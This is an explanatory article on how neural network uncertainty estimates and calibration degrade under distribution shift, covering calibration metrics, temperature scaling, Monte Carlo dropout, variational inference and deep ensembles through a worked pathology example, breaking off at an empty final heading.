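# How neural network uncertainty estimates degrade under distribution shift

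## What are calibration and distribution shift?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. A regression model outputs a number, often with an interval that should contain the true value with a stated probability. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers given 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data the model is used on. Engineers usually check calibration on data from the same distribution as the training data, called in-distribution data, and calibration tends to worsen when the distribution shifts.

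For example, a network might read microscope images of breast tissue and divide its probability among four classes: normal tissue, benign growth, carcinoma in situ (cancer cells still confined to the duct or lobule where they arose) and invasive carcinoma. Another might estimate a tumour's diameter and give a 90% interval, such as 12 to 18 millimetres. If both were trained only on slides from one hospital, a doctor at another hospital who wants to act on their probabilities needs to know whether the predictions there are still right as often as those probabilities imply.

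### Calibration of a classifier

The strictest definition covers all the classes at once. Write $f(X)$ for the list of probabilities that the network outputs for an image $X$, and $Y$ for the true class. The network is calibrated if, for every list of probabilities $p$ and every class $y$,

$$P(Y = y \mid f(X) = p) = p_y .$$

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give a medical illustration: if 1,000 patients each receive a 0.1 probability of cancer, about 100 of them should have it. Most experiments test a weaker condition, top-answer calibration, which concerns only the class with the highest probability. That probability is the model's confidence, and the condition is

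$$P(\text{top answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c .$$

If a network is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right, an example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). This condition covers only the class the network considers most likely, which matters in medicine. A network can be right half the time when it answers "benign" with 50% confidence, while the 10% probability it gives to invasive carcinoma is badly wrong. Kumar and colleagues use a similar case to argue for checking the less likely classes too.

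No finite test set can verify either condition exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share the same value. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| ,$$

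where acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf is the average confidence.

Suppose the tissue network classifies 100 slides from its own hospital. Sixty predictions have confidence 0.95, and 54 of them are right (accuracy 0.90). Forty have confidence 0.60, and 22 are right (accuracy 0.55). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. The network then classifies 100 slides from a second hospital with the same confidences, but its accuracy falls to 0.70 in the first group and 0.35 in the second. The ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.25.

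The absolute value hides the direction of the error. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, remove it and get the signed ECE:

$$\text{signed ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr) .$$

A negative value means overconfidence, and a positive one means underconfidence. The tissue network goes from −0.05 to −0.25. The sum equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so the bins no longer matter. A model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others can therefore score zero. Seligmann and colleagues report both versions for this reason, although the two were usually nearly the same size in their experiments because most models erred almost entirely in one direction.

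### Why ECE needs a proper score beside it

Suppose 60% of the hospital's slides show normal tissue, 25% benign growth, 5% carcinoma in situ and 10% invasive carcinoma. A program that ignores the image and outputs those four numbers every time is useless for diagnosis but perfectly calibrated. Its top answer is always "normal", at 60% confidence, and it is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero.

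The Brier score exposes the trick. It is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, average it over the $K$ classes for each input:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(p_k - \mathbf{1}[Y = k]\bigr)^2 .$$

For a single yes-or-no event with forecasts $p_n$ and outcomes $y_n$ (1 or 0), the Brier score reduces to the average of $(p_n - y_n)^2$. If 100 of 1,000 slides show invasive carcinoma, a constant forecast of 0.10 has a Brier score of 0.09. Suppose a network instead gives 0.82 to 100 slides, 82 of which show carcinoma, and 0.02 to the other 900, 18 of which do. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the network's Brier score is 0.032.

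The difference has a name. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out the standard split into three parts:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{E\bigl[(p - \pi(p))^2\bigr]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{E\bigl[(\pi(p) - \bar\pi)^2\bigr]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar\pi(1 - \bar\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

Here $\pi(p)$ is how often the event happens when the forecast is $p$, and $\bar\pi$ is how often it happens overall. Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The resolution term is higher when forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones, and it is zero for a constant forecast. The uncertainty term depends only on the data.

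The same split applies to the 100 slides from each hospital if the event is "the top answer is right". The last column shows what would have happened at the second hospital if confidence had fallen to match accuracy.

| | First hospital | Second hospital | Second hospital, confidence 0.70 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Average confidence | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
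| Reliability | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0294 | 0.0294 | 0.0294 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1824 | 0.2464 | 0.2464 |
| Brier score | 0.1555 | 0.2795 | 0.2170 |

Resolution did not move. At both hospitals the high-confidence answers are right 35 points more often than the low-confidence ones, so the ranking of answers still carries information. But reliability now exceeds resolution, and by Siegert's criterion the forecast has stopped being useful: a flat 56% on every answer would score 0.2464 and beat the network. (Anyone who wanted to state that 56% would first need some labelled slides from the second hospital.)

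*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Vieira, 2026) splits the Brier score differently, into three terms that are never negative. One is the squared gap between the average forecast and the average outcome. When the forecast is a model's confidence and the outcome is whether its prediction was correct, this term is the square of the signed ECE. Another is the squared gap between the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes. When outcomes vary, this term penalizes a constant forecast even if it matches the average outcome.

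The Brier score is a proper score. That means a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by stating anything other than their best estimate of the probability. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is proper as well:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n) ,$$

where $p(y_n \mid x_n)$ is the probability that the model gave to the true class. ECE is not proper, which is why the constant program could get a perfect result. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that the split into uncertainty, resolution and reliability holds for every strictly proper score, so NLL also mixes calibration with informativeness.

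The two proper scores, NLL and the Brier score, differ in how they treat rare, severe errors. If a slide shows invasive carcinoma and the network gave that class a probability of 0.01, the NLL for the slide is 4.6. At 0.0001 the NLL rises to 9.2, while the Brier score barely changes. Ovadia and colleagues criticize NLL because it can put too much weight on extreme probabilities, and the Brier score because it is insensitive to the probabilities of infrequent events.

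### How binning biases ECE

Binning can make ECE too low or too high. It makes ECE too low when a network is overconfident on half the predictions in a bin and underconfident on the other half, because the errors cancel in the average. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. When they tested a recalibrated image classifier, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with the customary 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

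The second distortion comes from small samples and makes the error look too large. A bin with a dozen predictions will miss its expected accuracy by chance, and the absolute value turns every miss, up or down, into a positive error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model, with confidences modelled on a real image network. Its ECE, measured on samples of 200 with 15 bins of equal width, was systematically well above the true value of zero. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less bias than bins of equal width.

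The choice of estimator can change which recalibration method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods on each of ten trained networks. The usual ECE identified the best method for three networks, and their own estimator identified it for seven. Their estimator puts the same number of predictions in each bin and uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises with confidence from bin to bin. They judged which method was best from curves fitted to the data, so that judgment is also an estimate.

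The upward bias in binned estimates of calibration error is an extra difficulty for work on shift, because it depends on accuracy, which shift changes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that, within one family of image models, more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. Binning may well explain a difference of 0.01 between two methods, but it can't explain a rise from 0.05 to 0.25 on a test set of thousands.

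### Calibration of intervals

For a regression model the counterpart of accuracy is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. If the interval for case $n$ runs from $l_n$ to $u_n$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,l_n \le y_n \le u_n\,\bigr] .$$

A model's 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time, which is a coverage of 0.90. If a model predicts the diameters of 100 tumours and only 72 fall inside their 90% intervals, the model is overconfident. Seligmann and colleagues compare expected and actual coverage at several levels and average the absolute gaps. They also report a signed average, which shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on balance.

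As with a constant forecast, intervals of the same width around every estimate can have exactly the right coverage without showing which estimates are less reliable. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, describe the same weakness in a related measure, which compares a model's stated variance with its actual error. A model that assigns the same uncertainty to every case gets a perfect score of zero if that uncertainty matches its overall error.

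### Kinds of shift

Every probability in these formulas is defined over some distribution of cases, so calibration is a property of a model and a distribution together. An ECE of 0.05 at one hospital does not by itself imply anything about the ECE at another, which depends on how the distribution has changed. Let $p(x, y)$ be the joint distribution of images and true classes in training, and $q(x, y)$ their joint distribution where the model is used.

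Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes ($q(x) \ne p(x)$), but the relation from input to answer stays the same ($q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$). The second hospital uses a stronger stain, so dark purple slides, rare in training, become common. A pathologist would still assign each slide to the same class. Ovadia and colleagues use the term broadly, for altered inputs whose true answer is still one of the model's classes.

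Label shift changes how often the classes occur but leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged: $q(y) \ne p(y)$ but $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. At the training hospital, 10% of slides from referred patients show invasive carcinoma. The network then moves to a screening programme where only 1% do. Cancers look the same in both places, but an ambiguous slide is less likely to show cancer in the screening programme, so the network's probabilities of cancer are too high there.

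Sometimes the relation between input and answer changes, so that $q(y \mid x) \ne p(y \mid x)$, even though each class may be as common as before. For example, if pathologists redraw the boundary between benign growth and carcinoma in situ, the same image can have a different correct answer, and the change can't be detected from the image alone.

The fourth case is an input whose true class is not among the model's possible outputs. For example, a slide showing lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells, fits none of the four classes, but the network must still assign them probabilities that sum to 1.

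A move between real hospitals usually mixes several of these, since patients, stains and scanners can all differ at once.

### What one would want under shift

Accuracy usually falls when the data shift, and no method of estimating uncertainty can guarantee that it won't. Ovadia and colleagues want confidence to fall along with accuracy, so that a model calibrated before the shift stays calibrated after it. When an input belongs to none of the classes the model knows, no prediction can be correct, so they instead want the model's probabilities to be spread widely over the classes.

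Minderer and colleagues mention passing low-confidence images to a physician as one use of such confidence. Suppose the tissue network's operators accept every answer with confidence of at least 0.9 and send the rest to a pathologist. At the first hospital they accept 60 answers, of which 6 are wrong. At the second they also accept 60, but 18 are wrong. If the network's confidence at the second hospital had fallen to 0.70 and 0.35 to match its accuracy, all 100 slides would have gone to the pathologist. The Brier score would still have been worse than at the first hospital (0.2170 against 0.1555), because calibrated confidence lets the operators see that accuracy has dropped but does not restore it.

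A model's uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. For example, a slide may be on the border between two classes, and experienced pathologists may disagree about it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, which more data could reduce. If a network was trained on few dark purple slides, many different rules would fit its training images equally well but classify dark purple slides differently. A shift to unfamiliar inputs should mainly raise epistemic uncertainty. An output probability of 50% can reflect either kind, because a single probability does not separate them.

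### Test sets for shift

Researchers have studied shift mostly on two sorts of data. One is corruption benchmarks, which are made by damaging ordinary test images with a program. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The types fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression), and each is applied at five severities, which makes 75 versions. There is also one extra type per group. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions. Because the severities are graded, researchers can plot accuracy and ECE against the size of the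 shift, which is rarely possible with real data.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS* because robustness to artificial shifts need not carry over to real ones. It contains ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, such as photographs from new wildlife cameras, satellite images from later years and molecules with unfamiliar structures. The test data come from new sources, a changed mix of familiar sources, or both. Camelyon17, which is close to the tissue example, contains about 456,000 patches of lymph node slides from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumour in patches from a hospital absent from training. Koh and colleagues included only shifts that cause a substantial drop in performance, and they list several real shifts that did not. WILDS can therefore be used to study how models behave under harmful real shifts, but not to estimate how often real shifts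 are harmful.

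## How do neural networks estimate their own uncertainty?

Using the probabilities from a single trained network, either as they are or after rescaling, takes the least compute of any way to estimate uncertainty. Methods that need more compute run several versions of the network on the same input and average their outputs. Versions fitted to the same data are expected to differ most on inputs where the data were least informative.

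### Softmax and temperature scaling

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}} .$$

If the tissue network's scores are 4 for normal tissue, 2 for benign growth, 0 for carcinoma in situ and 1 for invasive carcinoma, the probabilities are 0.83, 0.11, 0.02 and 0.04. Computing them takes only the one pass through the network that the prediction already needs.

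Networks usually learn their scores by minimizing NLL on the training data. NLL is a proper score, so minimizing it should reward accurate probabilities. But Guo and colleagues point out that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training NLL by becoming more confident. On ordinary test data, they typically measured an ECE of 4 to 10%, with 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

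Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every score by one number $T$:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i/T}} .$$

After training the network, an engineer freezes its weights and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on labelled held-out data. The network then divides all its scores by that $T$. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities (towards $1/K$ each as $T$ grows), and a value below 1 sharpens them. With $T = 2$, the four probabilities above become 0.58, 0.21, 0.08 and 0.13. Dividing by $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

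Suppose the 100 slides from the first hospital serve as held-out data, with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.55 at confidences of 0.95 and 0.60. If the remaining probability always goes to one other class, the best $T$ is about 1.36. It lowers the confidences to 0.90 and 0.57, and the ECE from 0.05 to about 0.01.

The search for $T$ takes a fraction of a second once the network has computed its scores for the held-out data. More flexible corrections can do worse. On the 110-layer network, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling, but a correction that multiplies the scores by a full matrix raised it to 25.5%. With 100 classes, that correction has about 10,000 parameters, and it overfitted the 5,000 held-out images. Temperature scaling is still a standard choice, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it the simplest and most effective post-hoc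 method.

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. A temperature $T$ fitted at the first hospital works at the second only if the same correction suits the network's scores there. A plain softmax gives an unfamiliar slide low confidence only if the slide's raw scores lie close together. Temperature scaling also relies on this, because it shrinks the gaps between scores by the same factor for every slide.

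### The Bayesian average over weights

Training produces one setting of a network's weights, but many other settings would fit the training data about as well and could give different predictions for an unfamiliar input. A single network's softmax probabilities don't reflect how much those predictions would differ. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a sketch of a two-class task. Outside the training data, a single fitted curve continues to extreme values, which the softmax converts to a probability of 1. Averaging over all the plausible curves gives a less extreme probability.

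Bayesian inference makes this average precise. It starts from a prior $p(w)$ over weight settings and updates it on the training data $D$ to a posterior, $p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$, which is high for settings that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. The prediction is then

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw .$$

Each weight setting contributes its own softmax probabilities, weighted by its posterior probability. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of practical size. Approximate methods instead obtain $S$ weight settings and average their predictions:

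$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s) .$$

Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles all predict with this sum and differ in how they obtain the settings $w_s$.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, it switches off a random subset of the network's units so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They run the network repeatedly on each input, switching off a new random subset of units each time, and average the outputs.

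The method works on any network that already uses dropout, and it needs only one stored copy of the network. Running $S$ passes multiplies the computation per prediction by $S$, although the passes can run in parallel. Ovadia and colleagues used 5 passes for text, 128 for photographs and 300 for handwritten digits.

Gal and Ghahramani give a Bayesian justification for dropout's uncertainty estimates. They prove that ordinary dropout training in effect fits the distribution over weights that random switching produces to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a distribution directly on functions. It does so by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For regression, the theory's predicted variance is the variance across passes plus a constant for noise.

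In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) doubt the Bayesian interpretation of dropout when its rate hasn't been tuned on the training data, because any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on those data. They find it more plausible to see dropout as averaging many networks that share weights. Concrete dropout partly addresses the objection by learning a separate rate for each layer during training. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) use it in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* for networks that replace slow engineering simulations.

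Monte Carlo dropout relies on the assumption that the thinned networks, each made by randomly dropping units, will give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. The reason is that training pushed them all towards the right answer only on the training data.

### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces each weight with a distribution. In the usual version, known as mean-field, weight $i$ has its own normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, independent of all the others. Let $q(w)$ be the resulting distribution over all the weights. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, fit it by minimizing

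$$\mathcal{F} = \text{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr] - E_{q}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] .$$

The first term penalizes moving away from the prior, and the second penalizes a poor fit to the training data. Minimizing their sum makes the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior as small as this family of distributions allows. A weight that barely affects the fit can keep a wide distribution. Each training step runs as follows:

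1. Draw a random number $\epsilon_i$ from a standard normal distribution for every weight.
2. Set $w_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i$, with $\sigma_i = \log(1 + e^{\rho_i})$ so that it stays positive.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute $\log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(D \mid w)$, a one-sample estimate of $\mathcal{F}$.
4. Adjust every $\mu_i$ and $\rho_i$ by gradient descent to reduce it.

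To make a prediction, the method draws $S$ sets of weights from $q$, runs the network with each set and averages the outputs. It stores two numbers per weight instead of one. In Blundell and colleagues' experiments, a training step took about twice as long as with dropout.

The choice of prior can considerably affect accuracy. Blundell and colleagues' network with 1,200 units per layer misclassified 2.04% of handwritten digits under a normal prior and 1.32% under a mixture of a wide and a narrow normal distribution. They also acknowledge that variational methods are known to underestimate uncertainty. These methods are also harder to apply to deep networks. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues made only one layer in each block of the network variational, removed a standard normalization step and tuned the starting values carefully.

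Estimating uncertainty by sampling a network's weights assumes that predictions on unfamiliar inputs depend on weights the training data left uncertain, so different samples give different predictions. Blundell and colleagues show this behaviour on a one-dimensional curve with gaps in the data. In the gaps, their method's intervals widened, while an ordinary network's predicted variance shrank to zero.

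Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference both have a version that saves computation by randomizing only the last layer. The earlier layers run once to turn the image into a fixed list of features, and the last layer runs $S$ times. If that layer accounts for 0.1% of the network's computation, 128 samples add about 13% to the computation for a prediction. Randomizing the whole network would multiply the computation by 128.

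Last-layer methods rely on unfamiliar images having unfamiliar features. Tangsali and colleagues describe how a Gaussian process built on a network's features can fail when the earlier layers map an unfamiliar input to features like those of the training data, because the Gaussian process then has no information that would raise its uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to last-layer dropout and last-layer variational inference, which also use only the features.

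### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble does not involve a distribution over weights at all. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give this recipe:

1. Choose the number of networks (they recommend five) and a proper score, such as NLL, as the training loss.
2. Give each network different random starting weights.
3. Train each one separately on the full training set, with the examples in a different random order.
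4. Run all of them on each new input and average their probabilities with equal weight.

The paper also describes an optional step, adversarial training, in which each network trains on the original examples and on copies shifted slightly in a direction that raises its loss. This helped on some datasets but not others.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and random starting points already make the networks different enough.

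For regression, each network outputs a mean $\mu_s$ and a variance $\sigma_s^2$. The combined mean $\mu_*$ is the average of the means, and the combined variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \sigma_s^2 + \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} (\mu_s - \mu_*)^2 .$$

Suppose three networks estimate a tumour's diameter at 14, 15 and 19 millimetres, each with a standard deviation of 1. The combined estimate is 16 millimetres with a variance of 1 + 4.67 = 5.67. Treating the result as a normal distribution gives a 90% interval of about 12.1 to 19.9 millimetres. The second network alone would have given 13.4 to 16.6.

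An ensemble of $S$ networks needs $S$ times the training, storage and prediction compute of a single network, although the networks can train and run in parallel. The first few networks bring most of the improvement. On ordinary ImageNet test images, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an NLL of 0.959 for one network, 0.809 for five and 0.789 for ten.

The costs below follow Ovadia and colleagues' accounting.

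| Method | Computation per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 1 pass | 1 network |
| Temperature scaling | 1 pass, plus a one-time run on the held-out data | 1 network |
| Last-layer dropout | 1 pass, plus $S - 1$ extra runs of the last layer | 1 network |
| Last-layer variational inference | 1 pass, plus $S - 1$ extra runs of the last layer | 1 network and a second last layer |
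| Monte Carlo dropout | $S$ passes | 1 network |
| Variational inference | $S$ passes | equivalent of 2 networks |
| Deep ensemble | $S$ passes | $S$ networks |

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their ensemble method non-Bayesian, even though it uses the same formula as Bayesian averaging. By their account, Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and puts more and more weight on the best one as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining its members, which may work better when none of the candidates is true. They add that even exact Bayesian averaging carries no guarantee under shift. They hope that independently trained networks will extrapolate differently on unfamiliar inputs, so that the averaged probabilities on unknown classes are closer to uniform.

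### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

Suppose three ensemble members classify an input as A or B, and they give A probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90. The ensemble averages these, so it predicts A with a confidence of 0.65. The members' confidences in their own predictions are 0.95 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.90 for A, which average about 0.92. The ensemble is less confident than its members because they predict different classes. Averaging can lower confidence in this way, but it can't raise it above the members' average confidence.

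An average of 0.65 could also come from three members that each give A 0.65. Entropy separates the two cases. For a list of probabilities $p$, the entropy $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$ is 0 when one class has all the probability and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of 1 at 50–50. Write $p_s$ for the probabilities from member $s$ and $\bar p$ for their average. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{KL}(p_s \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

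| Members' probabilities for A | Average | Total | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.934 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.285 | 0.001 |

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) uses the same split for Bayesian networks that predict continuous quantities. The average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder measures epistemic uncertainty. This remainder is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, or how much knowing the answer is expected to reveal about which weights are right. The variance formula for tumour diameters has the same structure, with 1 from the members' own variances and 4.67 from their disagreement.

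The split can help researchers choose which new examples to label. In one simulated problem, Depeweg and colleagues picked examples with high disagreement and reached a test log-likelihood of 1.18 (higher is better) after 150 rounds, compared with 0.57 when they picked by total entropy. In another, where total and epistemic uncertainty behaved alike, the two methods performed almost equally well.

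However, the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" need some care. The split between them can depend on the approximation method. Depeweg and colleagues' preferred approximation gave a split similar to that from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact and much slower sampling method, but standard variational inference did not. The average-entropy or average-variance term also does not always measure real randomness. Tangsali and colleagues work with deterministic simulations, where the same input always gives the same result, so they interpret the variance that their Gaussian process model learns from its leftover errors as a sign of the model's imperfection.

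Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the members share, as the last row of the table shows. If the members give A 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the ensemble's estimate is 0.95 with almost no disagreement, whether or not A is the right answer. Tangsali and colleagues note that neither Monte Carlo dropout nor a deep ensemble explicitly compares a new input with the training data. Either method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty rises on an unfamiliar input only if the passes or members happen to respond to it differently.

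## Why does calibration fail when the data shift?

### Easy and hard inputs with the same confidence

A network can lose its calibration even if its accuracy on each kind of input stays the same. A network is calibrated when its confidence matches its average accuracy over all inputs given that confidence, and that average depends on how common each kind of input is.

Suppose the tissue network gives a confidence of 0.80 to two groups of slides, pale and dark purple, which are equally common at the first hospital. It is right on 95% of the pale slides and 65% of the dark ones. Its average accuracy is 80%, so it is calibrated there. At the second hospital, where the stain is stronger, 80% of these slides are dark. Accuracy falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.71, but the confidence is still 0.80. This is covariate shift, so the relation between input and answer is the same at both hospitals.

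If a share $s$ of the slides is dark, the signed ECE is $0.15 - 0.30s$. At a hospital with 80% pale slides, the same network would be underconfident, with an accuracy of 0.89. The error can't exceed 0.15 in either direction, because a new mix of familiar inputs changes only each group's weight in the average.

A network that gave 0.95 to the pale slides and 0.65 to the dark ones would stay calibrated under any mix of the two. At the first hospital both networks have an ECE of zero, and only the Brier score differs (0.1375 for this network, 0.16 for the other).

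Calibration can fail even on new data from the same source. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained an image network on 10,000 computer-generated pictures of cars and trucks. During training, its ECE fell towards zero on the training pictures but rose on new ones until it was close to the network's error rate. Across several architectures, the gap between training and test ECE was no larger than the gap between training and test error. Carrell and colleagues present this as an empirical pattern with exceptions, and they did not test it under shift.

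### Certainty far from the data

A shift can also bring inputs unlike anything in the training data. The network's confidence on these inputs depends on how its learned function extrapolates beyond the data it was fitted to.

Many networks apply the ReLU function, $\max(0, t)$, between layers. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input, $z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the softmax confidence as close to 1 as one likes. The proof has three steps:

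1. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the line eventually stays in a single region.
2. In that region the score for class $k$ is $\alpha (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of every other class, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
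3. The softmax confidence in that class is $1 / (1 + \sum_j e^{-\text{lead over } j})$, which tends to 1 as the leads grow.

The result requires that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, and Hein's group expects any normally trained network to meet this condition.

A classifier with one input shows the effect. Suppose the input is $x$, the average diameter in micrometres of the cell nuclei on a slide, and $x$ ranges from 6 to 14 in the training slides. The classifier's score for carcinoma is $\max(0, x - 10)$ and its score for benign growth is $\max(0, 10 - x)$.

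| Diameter | Lead of carcinoma | Confidence | Confidence with $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 14 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.99995 |

The last two diameters lie well outside the training range, yet the classifier assigns them higher confidence than any diameter it was trained on. If a new scanner is set to the wrong magnification and doubles every reading, a benign slide with a true diameter of 9 is measured as 18. The classifier's output for that slide changes from "benign" at 0.73 confidence to "carcinoma" at 0.9997.

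Other kinds of model can become less confident far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples, so far away all the scores approach zero and the probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$. Adding a class can also help. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially built extra class comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the data.

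Networks that predict numbers have a related problem outside their training range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on $f(x) = x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. A ReLU network that continues the slope it learned at the edge predicts about 27 at $x = 6$ instead of 36, and its error grows as $x$ increases. Smoother activation functions do not necessarily prevent this. A network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, predicted about 1,100 at $x = 200$ instead of 40,000. The predictions of a sigmoid network, whose units have bounded outputs, levelled off.

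The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but an image's pixel values have a fixed range. Hein's group multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by increasing factors until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixels outside the permitted range, but after the researchers forced the values back into it, each ordinary network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

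On ordinary unfamiliar pictures, however, confidence fell. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.76 on ImageNet photographs from classes unlike those in CIFAR-10. The last two averages are still far too high, since none of the network's ten classes fits these pictures, but Hein and colleagues' theorem about distant inputs can't explain the drop.

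### Drift towards a constant

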